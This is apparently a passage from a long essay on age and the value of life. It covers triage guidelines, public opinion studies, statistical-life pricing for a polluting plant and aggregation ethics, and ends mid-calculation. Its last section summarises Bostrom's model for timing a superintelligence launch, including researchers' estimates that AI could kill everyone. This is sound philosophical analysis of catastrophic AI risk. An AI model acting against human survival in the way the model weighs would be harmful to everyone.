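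The system gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and babies and old people lower chances. The three authors argued that an adolescent, unlike a baby, has already received years of education and parental care, which would be wasted if she died before she could build a life on them. Dworkin gave a similar reason for thinking a teenager's death worse than a baby's. Williams's measure supports the opposite ranking, because a baby who dies has had the least life.

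Under this system Ann, at 25, would be in the most favoured group, and Bob would have a much lower chance of treatment. But Ann's poor prognosis would count against her. If a treatment gave her one more year and gave a man of 50 another 30, the principle of favouring the young would support treating her, while the principle about prognosis would support treating him. The system is intended as a framework, not an algorithm, and has no formula for weighing these principles, so two hospitals could both follow it and choose different patients.

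An appeal to investment also raises a worry about class, because more has been spent on a medical student than on a woman who left school at 16. Supporters can answer that the system goes by age, not by what was spent on each patient. But then it has to assume that a typical 20-year-old's life is more developed than a typical 2-year-old's, and that this makes the 20-year-old's claim stronger. The first assumption is plausible, but many parents would dispute the second.

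### Life stages in the pandemic guidelines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, committees in many countries had only weeks to decide how age should affect triage. *Systemising triage* compares 13 national guidelines, which used age in several ways.

The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences came closest to an age limit. It told units that were short of beds to refuse patients over 85 who were moderately frail and patients over 65 who were severely frail. Ireland's health department objected to excluding whole categories of people, because this would suggest that some groups are more worth saving than others. The Austrian, German, Spanish and Swedish guidelines took a similar position.

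The British Medical Association, Ireland's health department and Pakistan's bioethics committee included longer survival among their aims, which tends to favour younger patients even if nobody considers age. The British Medical Association accepted that its approach might indirectly disadvantage older people, but argued that this would be lawful in a serious pandemic because the approach would save the most lives.

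Only a few bodies considered how many life stages a patient had already lived through, which is the fair innings idea itself. They included the Canadian Medical Association, Pakistan's committee, and the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society, which used life stages only to separate similar patients. Belgium and Spain refused to use them, Spain on grounds of equal dignity. Persad and his co-authors had already answered this kind of objection by pointing out that everyone who is old now was once young, much as Daniels did in defending age limits.

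Much depends on where age enters the decision. For example, suppose a 30-year-old has a 50% chance of surviving with a ventilator and would then live 50 more years, while a 70-year-old has a 70% chance and would live 15 more.

| Rule | Calculation | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival | 0.5 against 0.7 | The 70-year-old |
| Most expected life-years | 0.5 × 50 = 25 against 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 | The 30-year-old |
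| Life stages, only between patients with similar chances | Chances differ, so age does not count | The 70-year-old |
| Equal chances | One half each | Either |

The life-stage rule would have changed few decisions if it had been used only to separate similar patients. Spain's objection still applies, because someone who thinks age should not affect a person's claim will also reject it as a tie-breaker. Without age, something else has to break the tie. Of the 13 bodies, only the Canadian association recommended lotteries, and only for patients with similar prospects. The Swiss academy advised against them. The British Medical Association and the Spanish ministry endorsed treating patients in order of arrival, which favours people who live near a hospital or have someone to drive them there.

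### What members of the public say

Evidence about public opinion seems mixed. Some studies ask large numbers of people to choose between imaginary patients, while others have a small group discuss the principles for several hours.

People asked to choose between patients tend to favour the young. In a survey of 3,000 American households, published by the economists Cropper, Aydede and Portney in 1994, the median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old then had less than three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so the respondents were considering more than the number of years left. *One and done?* reports that surveys about allocating donated livers also found a preference for the young, though the most common reason people gave for their choices in general was that some patients were more likely to survive and benefit.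 Vermeulen and Krabbe report that in studies using hypothetical scenarios, people's preferences fitted the fair innings argument best, followed by proportional shortfall and then the severity of the illness. The more recent ventilator survey that Savulescu described fits the same pattern.

Groups that had time to discuss the question reached less uniform conclusions.

| Study | Participants | Subject | Result on age |
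|---|---|---|---|
| *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, August and September 2020 | 22 people from south-east London, in four two-hour online workshops | Who should get intensive care in a pandemic | Strong rejection of the fair innings argument |
| Gauvreau and colleagues, 2021 | 45 Canadians, in four online panels of three hours each | How to assess new drugs for children | Overwhelming support for putting children before adults |
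| NICE, July to September 2025 | 30 people recruited, of whom 23 attended all four workshops, over ten hours | Whether treatments for severe illness deserve extra weight | No consensus |

The Londoners heard presentations on four principles and then applied them to cases. They said that age is too weak an indicator of a patient's condition and that older people have as much to give to society as younger ones. They also rejected giving priority to people of working age so that everyone can finish the main projects of life, a rationale close to that of the complete lives system. One participant pointed out that people often start their projects when they retire.

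They also disliked lotteries, which they considered inappropriate when lives were at stake. Most preferred to save as many lives as possible, regardless of how long each patient would live afterwards, and a majority agreed that "a life is a life". By the end they wanted doctors to balance efficiency against equality and the protection of vulnerable people. They also wanted groups of doctors to make the decisions, using the guidelines as advice.

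Besides a fair share of years, the Canadians mentioned children's future potential, their vulnerability and the effect of their illness on their families. One panellist said that a grandmother, however much one loves her, has already lived up to her potential in a way that a 10-year-old has not.

Many participants in NICE's dialogue wanted to give extra weight to conditions that affect younger people, because they thought everyone deserves a fair chance of a long and healthy life. But they did not want older people to lose treatment as a result, and some mentioned the taxes older people had paid. A minority thought that considering age at all was discriminatory. Most participants nevertheless opposed extra weight for drugs that extend the lives of older people who are near death, partly because they thought palliative care would help those patients more.

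### Why the answers differ

The two studies involved different kinds of people. The London researchers made a particular effort to include people over 60, so 8 of the 25 people they recruited were 65 or over. Of the 45 Canadian participants, only one was 65 or over, 14 were between 16 and 21, and another 10 were caring for children with serious illnesses. A group like that was unlikely to put adults first.

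The questions also differed. The Canadians did not have to consider any patients who would lose out to sick children, while the Londoners had to think about the people a hospital would turn away, and did so shortly after a wave of infection had killed many care home residents. People in NICE's workshops changed their minds when they learned that money for a new treatment comes out of other care. Very few had realised this beforehand, and afterwards many thought NICE should use the severity weights less often.

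Surveys also make it hard to refuse the choice. If a questionnaire describes two patients who differ only in age, respondents have to choose by age or pick at random. In a workshop they can ask about the patients' chances of survival, suggest another principle or object to the whole exercise. The London participants thought that no estimate of life expectancy could be reliable, but respondents can't express that doubt in a survey that specifies how many years each patient will gain.

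Finally, someone can prefer the younger patient in a particular case and still reject a general rule of favouring the younger. They can consistently put a 10-year-old before a woman of 80 but refuse to put a 35-year-old before a 50-year-old, and Harris allowed this in his limited version of the fair innings argument. The Canadian panellists were thinking about children and grandparents, whereas a formula like Williams's applies to every pair of ages.

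Each of the three discussion groups was too small to show how common these views are in the population, but they are useful for the reasons people gave. The survey results suggest that most people would give some priority to the young when patients are otherwise alike, and the discussions suggest that they would not accept age as the main rule for an intensive care unit. A severity weight for drugs is easier to defend to both survey respondents and discussion participants, because it denies nobody a bed for being old. But Norway's version favours the young much more than England's, and NICE's dialogue gives little reason to think the English public has settled on either.

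### Protecting the plant's neighbours

Suppose the government has licensed the plant and can afford only one of two safety measures. Air filters in care homes would save 8 residents aged 80 each year, and each would live 5 more years. Filters in workplaces would save one resident aged 40 each year, who would live 40 more years. Each measure would save 40 life-years a year. If all those years are in full health, they are also 40 QALYs, so the decision depends on how much priority the younger resident should have.

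| Rule | Care homes | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 8 | 1 |
| QALYs, unweighted | 40 | 40 |
| England's weights, without discounting | 68 | 68 |
| Norway, Magnussen group's bands | 56 | 120 |
| Illustrative weight for a 75-year span | 40 | 75 |

The English weights do not break the tie, because every victim would lose all of their remaining years and so has a proportional shortfall of 1. Both the Norwegian bands and the illustrative weight favour the workplaces. Most of the London participants, who wanted to save lives without counting years, would presumably choose the care homes, and it is hard to tell the eight residents there that they are wrong. The residents are asking the government to protect them from soot that it allowed the plant to release, rather than asking for more than their share of a scarce drug, and they still have a right not to be killed after they turn 75.

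## Weighing small risks to many people against money

Choosing between filters for care homes and filters for workplaces means comparing some people's lost years with other people's, but the licence decision means comparing 20 deaths a year with £60 million. Governments compare deaths with money whenever they decide whether a safer road junction or a cleaner chimney is worth its cost, and they do so by putting a price on small changes in the risk of death.

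### How governments price a risk

The *value of a statistical life* is the money people will exchange for a small change in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that change. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one of them kills an extra 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays £200 a year more. The workers' choices then imply

value of a statistical life = £200 ÷ (1/10,000) = £2 million.

In other words, 10,000 workers together accept £2 million for a risk that will probably kill one of them. Hardly any of them would agree to certain death for that sum. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual British departments use to compare costs and benefits, likewise describes its "value of a prevented fatality" as the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. It warns that leaving the figure out would in effect value human safety at zero.

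American agencies have relied mostly on wages. The figure that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used for many years is based on 26 studies, of which 21 compared the pay of safer and more dangerous jobs and 5 were surveys. Their estimates ranged from under $1 million to well over $10 million. Wages are evidence of what people actually do, but workers may not know their risks or may have no safer job to go to. Hardly any of the workers are as old as 80, and those who take dangerous work may mind danger less than other people.

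Britain has relied on surveys, and its official figure draws heavily on a 1997 study of 167 people. The researchers asked the most people would pay to avoid a particular injury, and then the highest risk of death they would accept to avoid it. Someone who answered £3,000 and 1 in 500 implicitly values a statistical life at £1.5 million.

Researchers can estimate the *value of a life-year* by dividing the value of a statistical life by the years a typical victim loses, or by asking people directly. The second method has given odd results. In a 2004 survey for the British environment department, a team led by the economist Susan Chilton asked separate groups to value one, three or six more months of life in normal health. The answers implied that a life-year was worth £27,630 in the one-month group, £9,430 in the three-month group and £6,040 in the six-month group. In effect, people offered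 about £2,300 for one month and only about £3,000 for six. The government was still looking for a better method when it published Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*. HM Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output and medical care. The transport minister Baroness Vere gave Parliament a figure of £1.75 million for roads, in 2010 prices. British government departments have valued a year in full health at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million per statistical life for 2024. According to The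 Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, the EPA's figure was roughly $11.7 million, but the agency has stopped applying it to the main air pollutants.

### The plant in money

The plant would bring in £3 million for each death (£60 million ÷ 20) and £250,000 for each life-year lost (£60 million ÷ 240). Shared equally among the million residents, the loss is

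240 × 8,766 hours ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.1 hours each per year,

and the gain is £60 each.

At HSE's figure, the deaths cost £45.3 million a year, £14.7 million less than the plant earns, so the plant passes. It also passes at £70,000 per life-year, which puts the cost at £16.8 million. At the EPA's figure, about £9 million if a pound buys $1.30, the deaths cost £180 million, three times what the plant earns. A British official would therefore approve a plant that an American official using the old figure would have had to reject.

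Americans are richer on average, which explains part of the gap. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, note that the value of a statistical life rises with a person's wealth and with the risk they already face, since money is less useful to someone who will probably not live to spend it. If governments used each person's own figure, they would have a reason to put polluting plants where poor people live. Using one national average avoids this.

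The plant also exposes some residents to far more than the average risk. For a resident facing the average risk of 1 in 50,000, £60 a year amounts to £3 million per statistical death, which is more than HSE's figure. For the 8,000 residents aged 80, whose risk is 1 in 500, it amounts to £30,000. Compensating each of them at HSE's figure would take about £4,500 a year. The plant still passes a cost-benefit analysis, because the method adds up gains and losses across the whole region. Its defenders say that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, but the method doesn't require the winners to pay.

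### How the unit decides whose loss counts

| Unit | 16 residents aged 80 | 4 residents aged 40 | Older residents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Life-years lost | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| Years lost below age 75 | 0 | 140 | 0% |

An official who puts a price on each death mostly protects the old, while one who puts a price on each life-year mostly protects the middle-aged. The choice can also affect whether the plant gets a licence. If it earned £30 million instead of £60 million, it would be refused at HSE's price per death but approved at £70,000 per life-year.

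Counting only the years lost below 75 has a worse consequence. The 16 older deaths would cost nothing, and so would 1,600 of them.

Discounting changes the shares too. At the 1.5% annual rate HM Treasury prescribes for effects on life and health, the older residents' share of the lost life-years rises from 33% to 39%. At a flat 3.5%, the Treasury's usual rate for the first 30 years of a project, the share would be 46%.

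A practical argument for pricing life-years rather than deaths is that the total life-years lost can be estimated without knowing how many people lost them. British officials estimate how much pollution raises death rates and then, as *Air quality appraisal impact pathways approach* explains, use life tables to simulate survival at each age. In 2010 the government's advisory committee on the medical effects of air pollution estimated that Britain lost 340,000 life-years to fine particles in 2008. This was equivalent to about 29,000 deaths, each nearly 12 years early. But the committee thought pollution might instead have contributed to as many as 200,000 deaths, each about two years early. Similarly, the plant's 240 life-years could be 20 people losing 12 years on average, as stipulated, or 1,000 people losing about three months. A price per death would make the second pattern fifty times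 as costly as the first.

For smaller decisions, British officials use a price per tonne of pollution. Defra's *Damage cost update 2025* (2025) sets it at £114,411 for the finest soot, and most of that reflects deaths from long-term exposure. At that price, a plant earning £60 million a year would fail a cost-benefit test if it released more than about 524 tonnes annually. The price covers only harm within the United Kingdom, so it leaves out harm to people in Belgium who breathe British soot.

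### Weighting years by how long people have lived

Economists have tried to make the fair innings argument more precise. In *Fair innings* (2021), Adler, Ferranna and colleagues ask how much better a society becomes when it slightly reduces one person's risk of dying this year. They give three answers and compare them with the value of a statistical life.

In their model, a life is a series of years, and each year adds well-being that depends on the person's income. A utilitarian adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, so for a utilitarian the value of removing a person's risk is

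expected lifetime well-being if she survives the year − lifetime well-being if she dies in it.

A prioritarian first transforms each person's lifetime well-being, for example by taking its square root, so that gains count for less the more a person already has. Suppose length of life stands in for well-being, and a drug could give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian would be indifferent. A prioritarian using square roots would choose the 20-year-old, because √30 − √20 ≈ 1.01 is greater than √80 − √70 ≈ 0.58.

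For the plant, the comparison is

- victim aged 40, who would have lived to 80: √80 − √40 = 2.62
- victim aged 80, who would have lived to 85: √85 − √80 = 0.275

The younger victim's loss counts about 9.5 times as much as the older one's, compared with 8 times in plain life-years. Steeper transformations favour the young more. A logarithmic one raises the ratio to 11.4, and the steepest that Adler and colleagues tested would raise it to 17. Even then, the older residents would account for 19% of the total loss. Prioritarian weighting always gives an old person's death some weight, unlike a cut-off at 75.

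Adler and colleagues prove that prioritarian values always favour the young in this sense, but the value of a statistical life may not. It can be higher for an older person even when a younger one would gain more well-being, for instance if the older person has more money to spend. They then simulated the American population, using national survival rates and five income levels. The value of a statistical life was generally more than 20 times as high for people near the top of the income distribution as for people of the same age near the bottom. For the utilitarian and prioritarian values, that ratio stayed between 0.5 and 3. With a moderate degree of priority for the worse off, the young took priority and income made almost no difference. The researchers think this matches what most people believe.

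A single national price per death fits none of these theories, because they all give different values at different ages. That is a weakness only if one of the theories is right. Someone who thinks a government should protect its citizens equally has a reason to want a single price.

The model also assumes that income is the only thing that makes one year better than another, so it leaves out illness. But it does include past income. If two 80-year-olds differ only in that one has been poor all her life, a prioritarian gives more weight to protecting the poorer one. This partly answers Wagland's complaint that rules based on age alone overlook how hard some old people's lives have been.

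### A discount in 2003 and a zero in 2026

When the US EPA analysed the Bush administration's Clear Skies plan for power plants, it published an alternative estimate beside its main one. The alternative valued preventing the death of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and of someone over 70 at $2.3 million, which is 37% less. The reduction came from British survey research in the 1980s on what people of different ages would pay for safety.

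Critics called it the "senior death discount", and older people protested at the agency's public meetings. In May 2003, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman said the agency would not use the discount in its decisions. John Graham, the White House official who oversaw the review of regulations, told agencies to stop using it. He still encouraged them to count life-years, but suggested that each year might be worth more to older people, who have fewer left.

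The evidence for the discount was thin. In surveys in Canada and the United States, published in 2004, Anna Alberini and colleagues found at most a modest fall in willingness to pay after 70. Most of the very old patients in Tsevat's study would give up hardly any time for better health, which also suggests that people do not care much less about their lives when they have less time left.

The protest was odd in one respect, because British officials routinely count life-years, which can discount older people's deaths by much more than 37%, with much less controversy. Applied to the plant at HSE's price, a 37% discount would reduce the cost of the deaths from £45.3 million to £31.9 million. Counting life-years reduces it to £16.8 million and values an 80-year-old victim at 87.5% less than a 40-year-old one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended life-years at the time, partly on the ground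 that everyone who is old was once young, an argument Daniels also uses to defend age limits.

In 2026 the EPA went much further than a discount and, in a final rule of 12 January on power plant turbines, gave no monetary value to preventing deaths and illnesses by reducing fine soot and ozone (Reilly, *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, 2026). The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026) and described the change as applying "for now" (GBH, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026).

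The estimates are uncertain, as the range of the 26 studies shows, but an agency can publish a range, and every study's estimate is above zero. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped to develop the government's method more than forty years ago, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". A rule's costs to industry still appear in dollars, so a reader who compares costs with benefits will find only costs.

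Other groups still estimate the harm in dollars. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from dirtier air after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. The effect of the EPA's change also depends on the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Clean Air Act does not let the agency consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, so the dollar figures should not have decided those standards. They matter more for rules about particular industries, such as the one on turbines.

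### Whether a small risk infringes a claim

All these calculations assume that it is permissible to weigh money against the deaths, which is doubtful if the plant infringes the residents' right not to be killed. The operator can still reply that it only exposes each resident to a small risk.

One answer is that the deaths infringe people's rights but the risk does not. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson doubted that people have a general claim against being put at risk, as opposed to being harmed. On this view, the 20 residents who die each year have a very serious complaint, and the other 999,980 have none. But suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. Most people think he wronged her, although he did not harm her.

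If he did, people have some claim against risk itself. It is hard to say how small a risk has to be before the claim no longer applies, because a woman who drives to the shops puts everyone along the road at some tiny risk. Defenders of the claim can accept that she infringes it but say she does so permissibly, as the hiker did when he burned the furniture. They can also point out that her neighbours impose the same risk on her, while the plant's neighbours impose nothing comparable on its operator.

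The small size of the risk does not by itself excuse the operator. If the same soot spread over ten million people instead of one million, each person's risk could fall to 1 in 500,000 while the soot still killed 20 people a year. Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when they affect very many people.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

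The residents' claims look very different before and after the deaths. We can judge the plant by *prospects* (philosophers say *ex ante*), asking whether it is a good bet for each resident given what anyone can know in advance, or by *outcomes* (*ex post*), asking how strong a complaint the eventual losers will have.

The philosopher Johann Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Any parent might reasonably want the second vaccine, and it is the better choice if we judge by prospects. But it will kill, or fail to save, about 1,000 children, and each of their deaths is worse than any one child's paralysed leg.

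Whether the plant improves people's prospects depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose there are 12,000 residents aged 40, so that each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being killed at that age. This year, a 40-year-old loses 4.9 days of expected life and an 80-year-old loses 3.7. At £70,000 per year of life, those losses are worth about £930 and £700, while each person gets only £60. Over a whole life, the money outweighs the loss. A baby born as the plant opens can expect to lose about 8.5 days, worth about £1,600, and to receive about £4,800.

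| Resident when the plant opens | Expected loss over the rest of life | Income from the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | £1,600 | £4,800 |
| Aged 40 | £1,600 | £2,400 |
| Aged 80 | £700 | £300 |

So the plant is a reasonable bet for most people and a bad one for residents close to 80. The operator could make it a fair bet for them by paying each 80-year-old £700 a year, at a total cost of £5.6 million. Someone who judges by prospects requires only that the bet be good for each of them, not that they consent to it.

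If we judge a proposal by each person's prospects, the verdict can depend on not knowing who will die. Suppose a laboratory could identify the 20 people the soot will kill next year and sealed their names in an envelope. While the envelope stays shut, each resident faces a small risk. Once an official opens it, those 20 people are certain to die, and the plant is clearly a very bad prospect for them. It seems strange that the licence should be acceptable only if nobody looks. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) that if officials know they would refuse the licence after reading the names, whichever names they were, they should refuse it without reading them.

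On the other side, the same reasoning would make officials choose the vaccine that paralyses one leg in every child, although each child's parents might beg for the other one. Adler and colleagues report a mathematical counterpart to this disagreement, in which a prioritarian has to give up one of two appealing principles. The first is to choose a policy if it improves everyone's prospects. The second is to choose a policy if it is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of overall value, and more likely to reach some levels.

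The choice also affects how much age matters. If prioritarians judge by prospects, they give extra weight to people with short expected lives. A 40-year-old near the plant still expects to live to almost 80, and she becomes much worse off than her older neighbours only if she turns out to be one of the four. She therefore gets only about 3% more weight than an 80-year-old who expects to reach 85, and her loss would count about 8.2 times as much as the older resident's instead of 9.5 times.

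HM Treasury says that its values for life and health are not meant for emergencies or rescues, so officials would not apply them to a trapped miner, who is known to face death without rescue. Someone who judges by outcomes can ask why the plant's victims should have less protection merely because nobody knows yet who they are.

### Whether many small gains can outweigh a death

Even if the deaths are what count, a million small gains might justify them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and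 people object to principles one at a time, on the strength of their own reasons. No viewer has a reason nearly as strong as Jones's, and viewers cannot combine theirs. On the same theory, the residents cannot combine their gains of £60 each.

If Scanlon is right, it is hard to see how a society could allow flying. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out in 2003 that aircraft occasionally crash on people who never chose to fly, and no passenger's convenience compares with a death on the ground. Scanlon's answer to such problems was that people may demand reasonable precautions, but not that others give up every activity that might kill someone. Alastair Norcross instead concluded that enough small conveniences can outweigh deaths, since a much lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think governments are obliged to impose one. But most of the people whom fast roads endanger also use them,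 so the roads may be a good bet for each of them. The comparison with roads supports licensing the plant only if the plant is also a good bet for everyone, and it is not a good bet for an 80-year-old.

Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a middle position, often called *limited aggregation*. In his view, officials should add up claims but ignore any that are too weak to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. His test for relevance is whether a person could permissibly put her own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. A man may keep his leg even if giving it up would save a stranger's life, so enough people's legs could together outweigh a death. But he may not let the stranger die to keep £60, so no number of £60 gains could outweigh a death.

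Limited aggregation struggles with intermediate cases. Perhaps enough lost legs outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh a lost leg, and so on through ever smaller harms down to the loss of £60. If each step holds and "outweighs" is transitive, enough £60 losses outweigh a death after all. Voorhoeve has to deny that it is transitive, and he accepts that which option is right can depend on what other options are available. Many people find that hard to believe, though perhaps less hard than the claim that a man should be left to die so that a crowd can watch football.

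The position also protects the plant's victims only if officials judge by outcomes. If they judge by prospects, the typical resident gives up 2.1 hours of expected life and gains £60. Those interests are similar in size, so all of them are relevant, and adding them up amounts to cost-benefit analysis again.

The operator's best argument may be that the government could tax the whole £60 million and spend it on health care. At £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's usual range, this would gain about 1,700 QALYs a year, seven times the 240 life-years lost. Some of the patients would otherwise die, so their claims are clearly relevant, and limited aggregation would favour the plant. But the survival lottery would also save more life than it took. Someone who accepts side constraints will reject the plant, as they reject the lottery, because the government would be licensing the killing of some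 people to treat others.

### The licence on each view

| Approach | What officials compare with the plant's income | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's value per death | £45.3 million | Grant |
| EPA's former value per death | £180 million | Refuse |
| £70,000 per life-year | £16.8 million | Grant |
| EPA's practice for soot since January 2026 | Nothing | Grant |
| Prospects over each person's remaining life | A small expected loss for each resident | Grant, if the oldest residents get more than £60 |
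| Outcomes, with limited aggregation | 20 deaths, against gains of £60 each | Refuse |
| Outcomes, if the income pays for health care | 240 life-years, against about 1,700 QALYs | Grant, unless the right not to be killed forbids it |

Officials can usually consider safer designs for the plant as well as approving or rejecting the one proposed. HM Treasury intends its value of a prevented fatality partly for comparing designs with different levels of risk. Suppose filters on the chimney would cost the operator £5 million a year and halve the deaths. Their benefit would be £22.6 million at HSE's price, or £8.4 million at £70,000 per life-year. Scanlon would presumably count the filters as a reasonable precaution, and they would improve every resident's prospects. The EPA's present approach is the only one in the table that gives officials no reason to insist on them.

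## Risking present lives for much longer ones: the superintelligence argument

The plant would take years of life from a few residents so that others could have money. Other proposals would put everyone at risk and offer everyone more life in return. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if it might cure ageing and might also kill everyone.

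Bostrom thinks launching superintelligence would be more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great change everyone now alive will die within decades. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

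### The simple model

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

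Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition also allows for later years being better or worse than present ones:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If years after the launch are twice as good as years before it, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

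Some AI researchers' estimates of the danger are well below 97%. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in an interview but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. These are not quite estimates of x, because they don't assume an immediate launch. Even so, the last two would be too high to justify a launch if success brought only 60 years.

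### When extra years count for less

The simple model treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore also uses a formula on which each additional year adds less than the one before. Health economists' estimates suggest that the value of T years is proportional to T raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and his middle figure is 0.74. Applied to the simple model, it gives a limit of

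1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 = 92.8%.

Someone with these preferences would want at least a 60% chance of winning the coin toss, and many people would surely want more. If someone insisted on a 90% chance, the same kind of formula would put their limit for the 1,400-year prize at about 42%.

Bostrom also considers discounting distant years. At a 3% annual rate, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year today. This lowers the limit much more than his middle figure for diminishing value does.

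| Assumption | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Later years are twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Extra years add less and less (power of 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| Distant years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 15% |

Distance alone seems a weak reason for a person to care less about a future year. McMahan's time-relative interest account offers a better one, because a woman of 40 may have little in common with the person she would be at 900. Suppose her connection to her later self averaged 0.9 over the next 40 years but only 0.1 over the next 1,400. Weighted by connection, those periods would count as 36 and 140 years, and the highest risk of death she should accept would be 74%.

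### When to launch

The choice is not only between launching now and never launching, because safety research may reduce the danger while people wait. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best date is 9.4 years away, when the risk will be about 19%. If it falls by only 5% a year, the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 32%, since further waiting would buy less safety.

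The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If people have 40 more years on average and the death rate is constant, 1 person in 40 dies each year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 1 in 130 a year. If the formula used the actual rate, and the risk fell by 10% a year, the best moment to launch would come when the risk reached about 6% instead of 19%. The 6% figure would rise somewhat as the present population aged.

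Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programmes or turn into a permanent ban.

### Who is badly off

Some people have a stronger interest in an early launch than others. A woman of 80 may die during a ten-year delay, while a girl of 10 almost certainly will not. Someone poor or in constant pain also has less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, generally favours an earlier date. But length of life can also make a person better or worse off, and he considers four ways of counting it.

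| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly people nearer 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Having reached about 70 (the "full cup") | Those who might die before 70 | Much later |

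Bostrom rejects counting only the years a person has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far. Their lives would be equally long without the drug, so counting total years gives them equal claims.

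Counting total years is close to Williams's version of the fair innings argument, but it favours older people in the choice of when to launch superintelligence. In a hospital, a young patient with a fatal illness will usually have a shorter life than an old one. In the population of a rich country, most young people can expect to live longer than their grandparents because medicine will probably go on improving. People around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns can expect to. Someone who wants to help those with the shortest lives might therefore favour the young in a hospital and the old in choosing a launch date. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

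### The full cup

On the fourth view, a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. Dying earlier is bad for a person, but living much longer is not significantly better. Bostrom distinguishes this view from the fair innings argument, which is about fairness between people. If humans normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be about 500 years, but on the fourth view a life would still be full at about 70.

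On a strict version, years after 70 count for nothing. Take a woman of 30, who is about average in the simple model. If she were certain to reach 70 anyway, a launch could only take years from her, and she should accept no risk at all. Suppose more realistically that a quarter of people aged 30 die before 70, at an average age of 58. Without superintelligence she can expect

0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 28 = 37

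years that count. A successful launch would raise this only to 39.4, because a few people would still die young. Her limit is therefore

1 − 37/39.4 = 6%,

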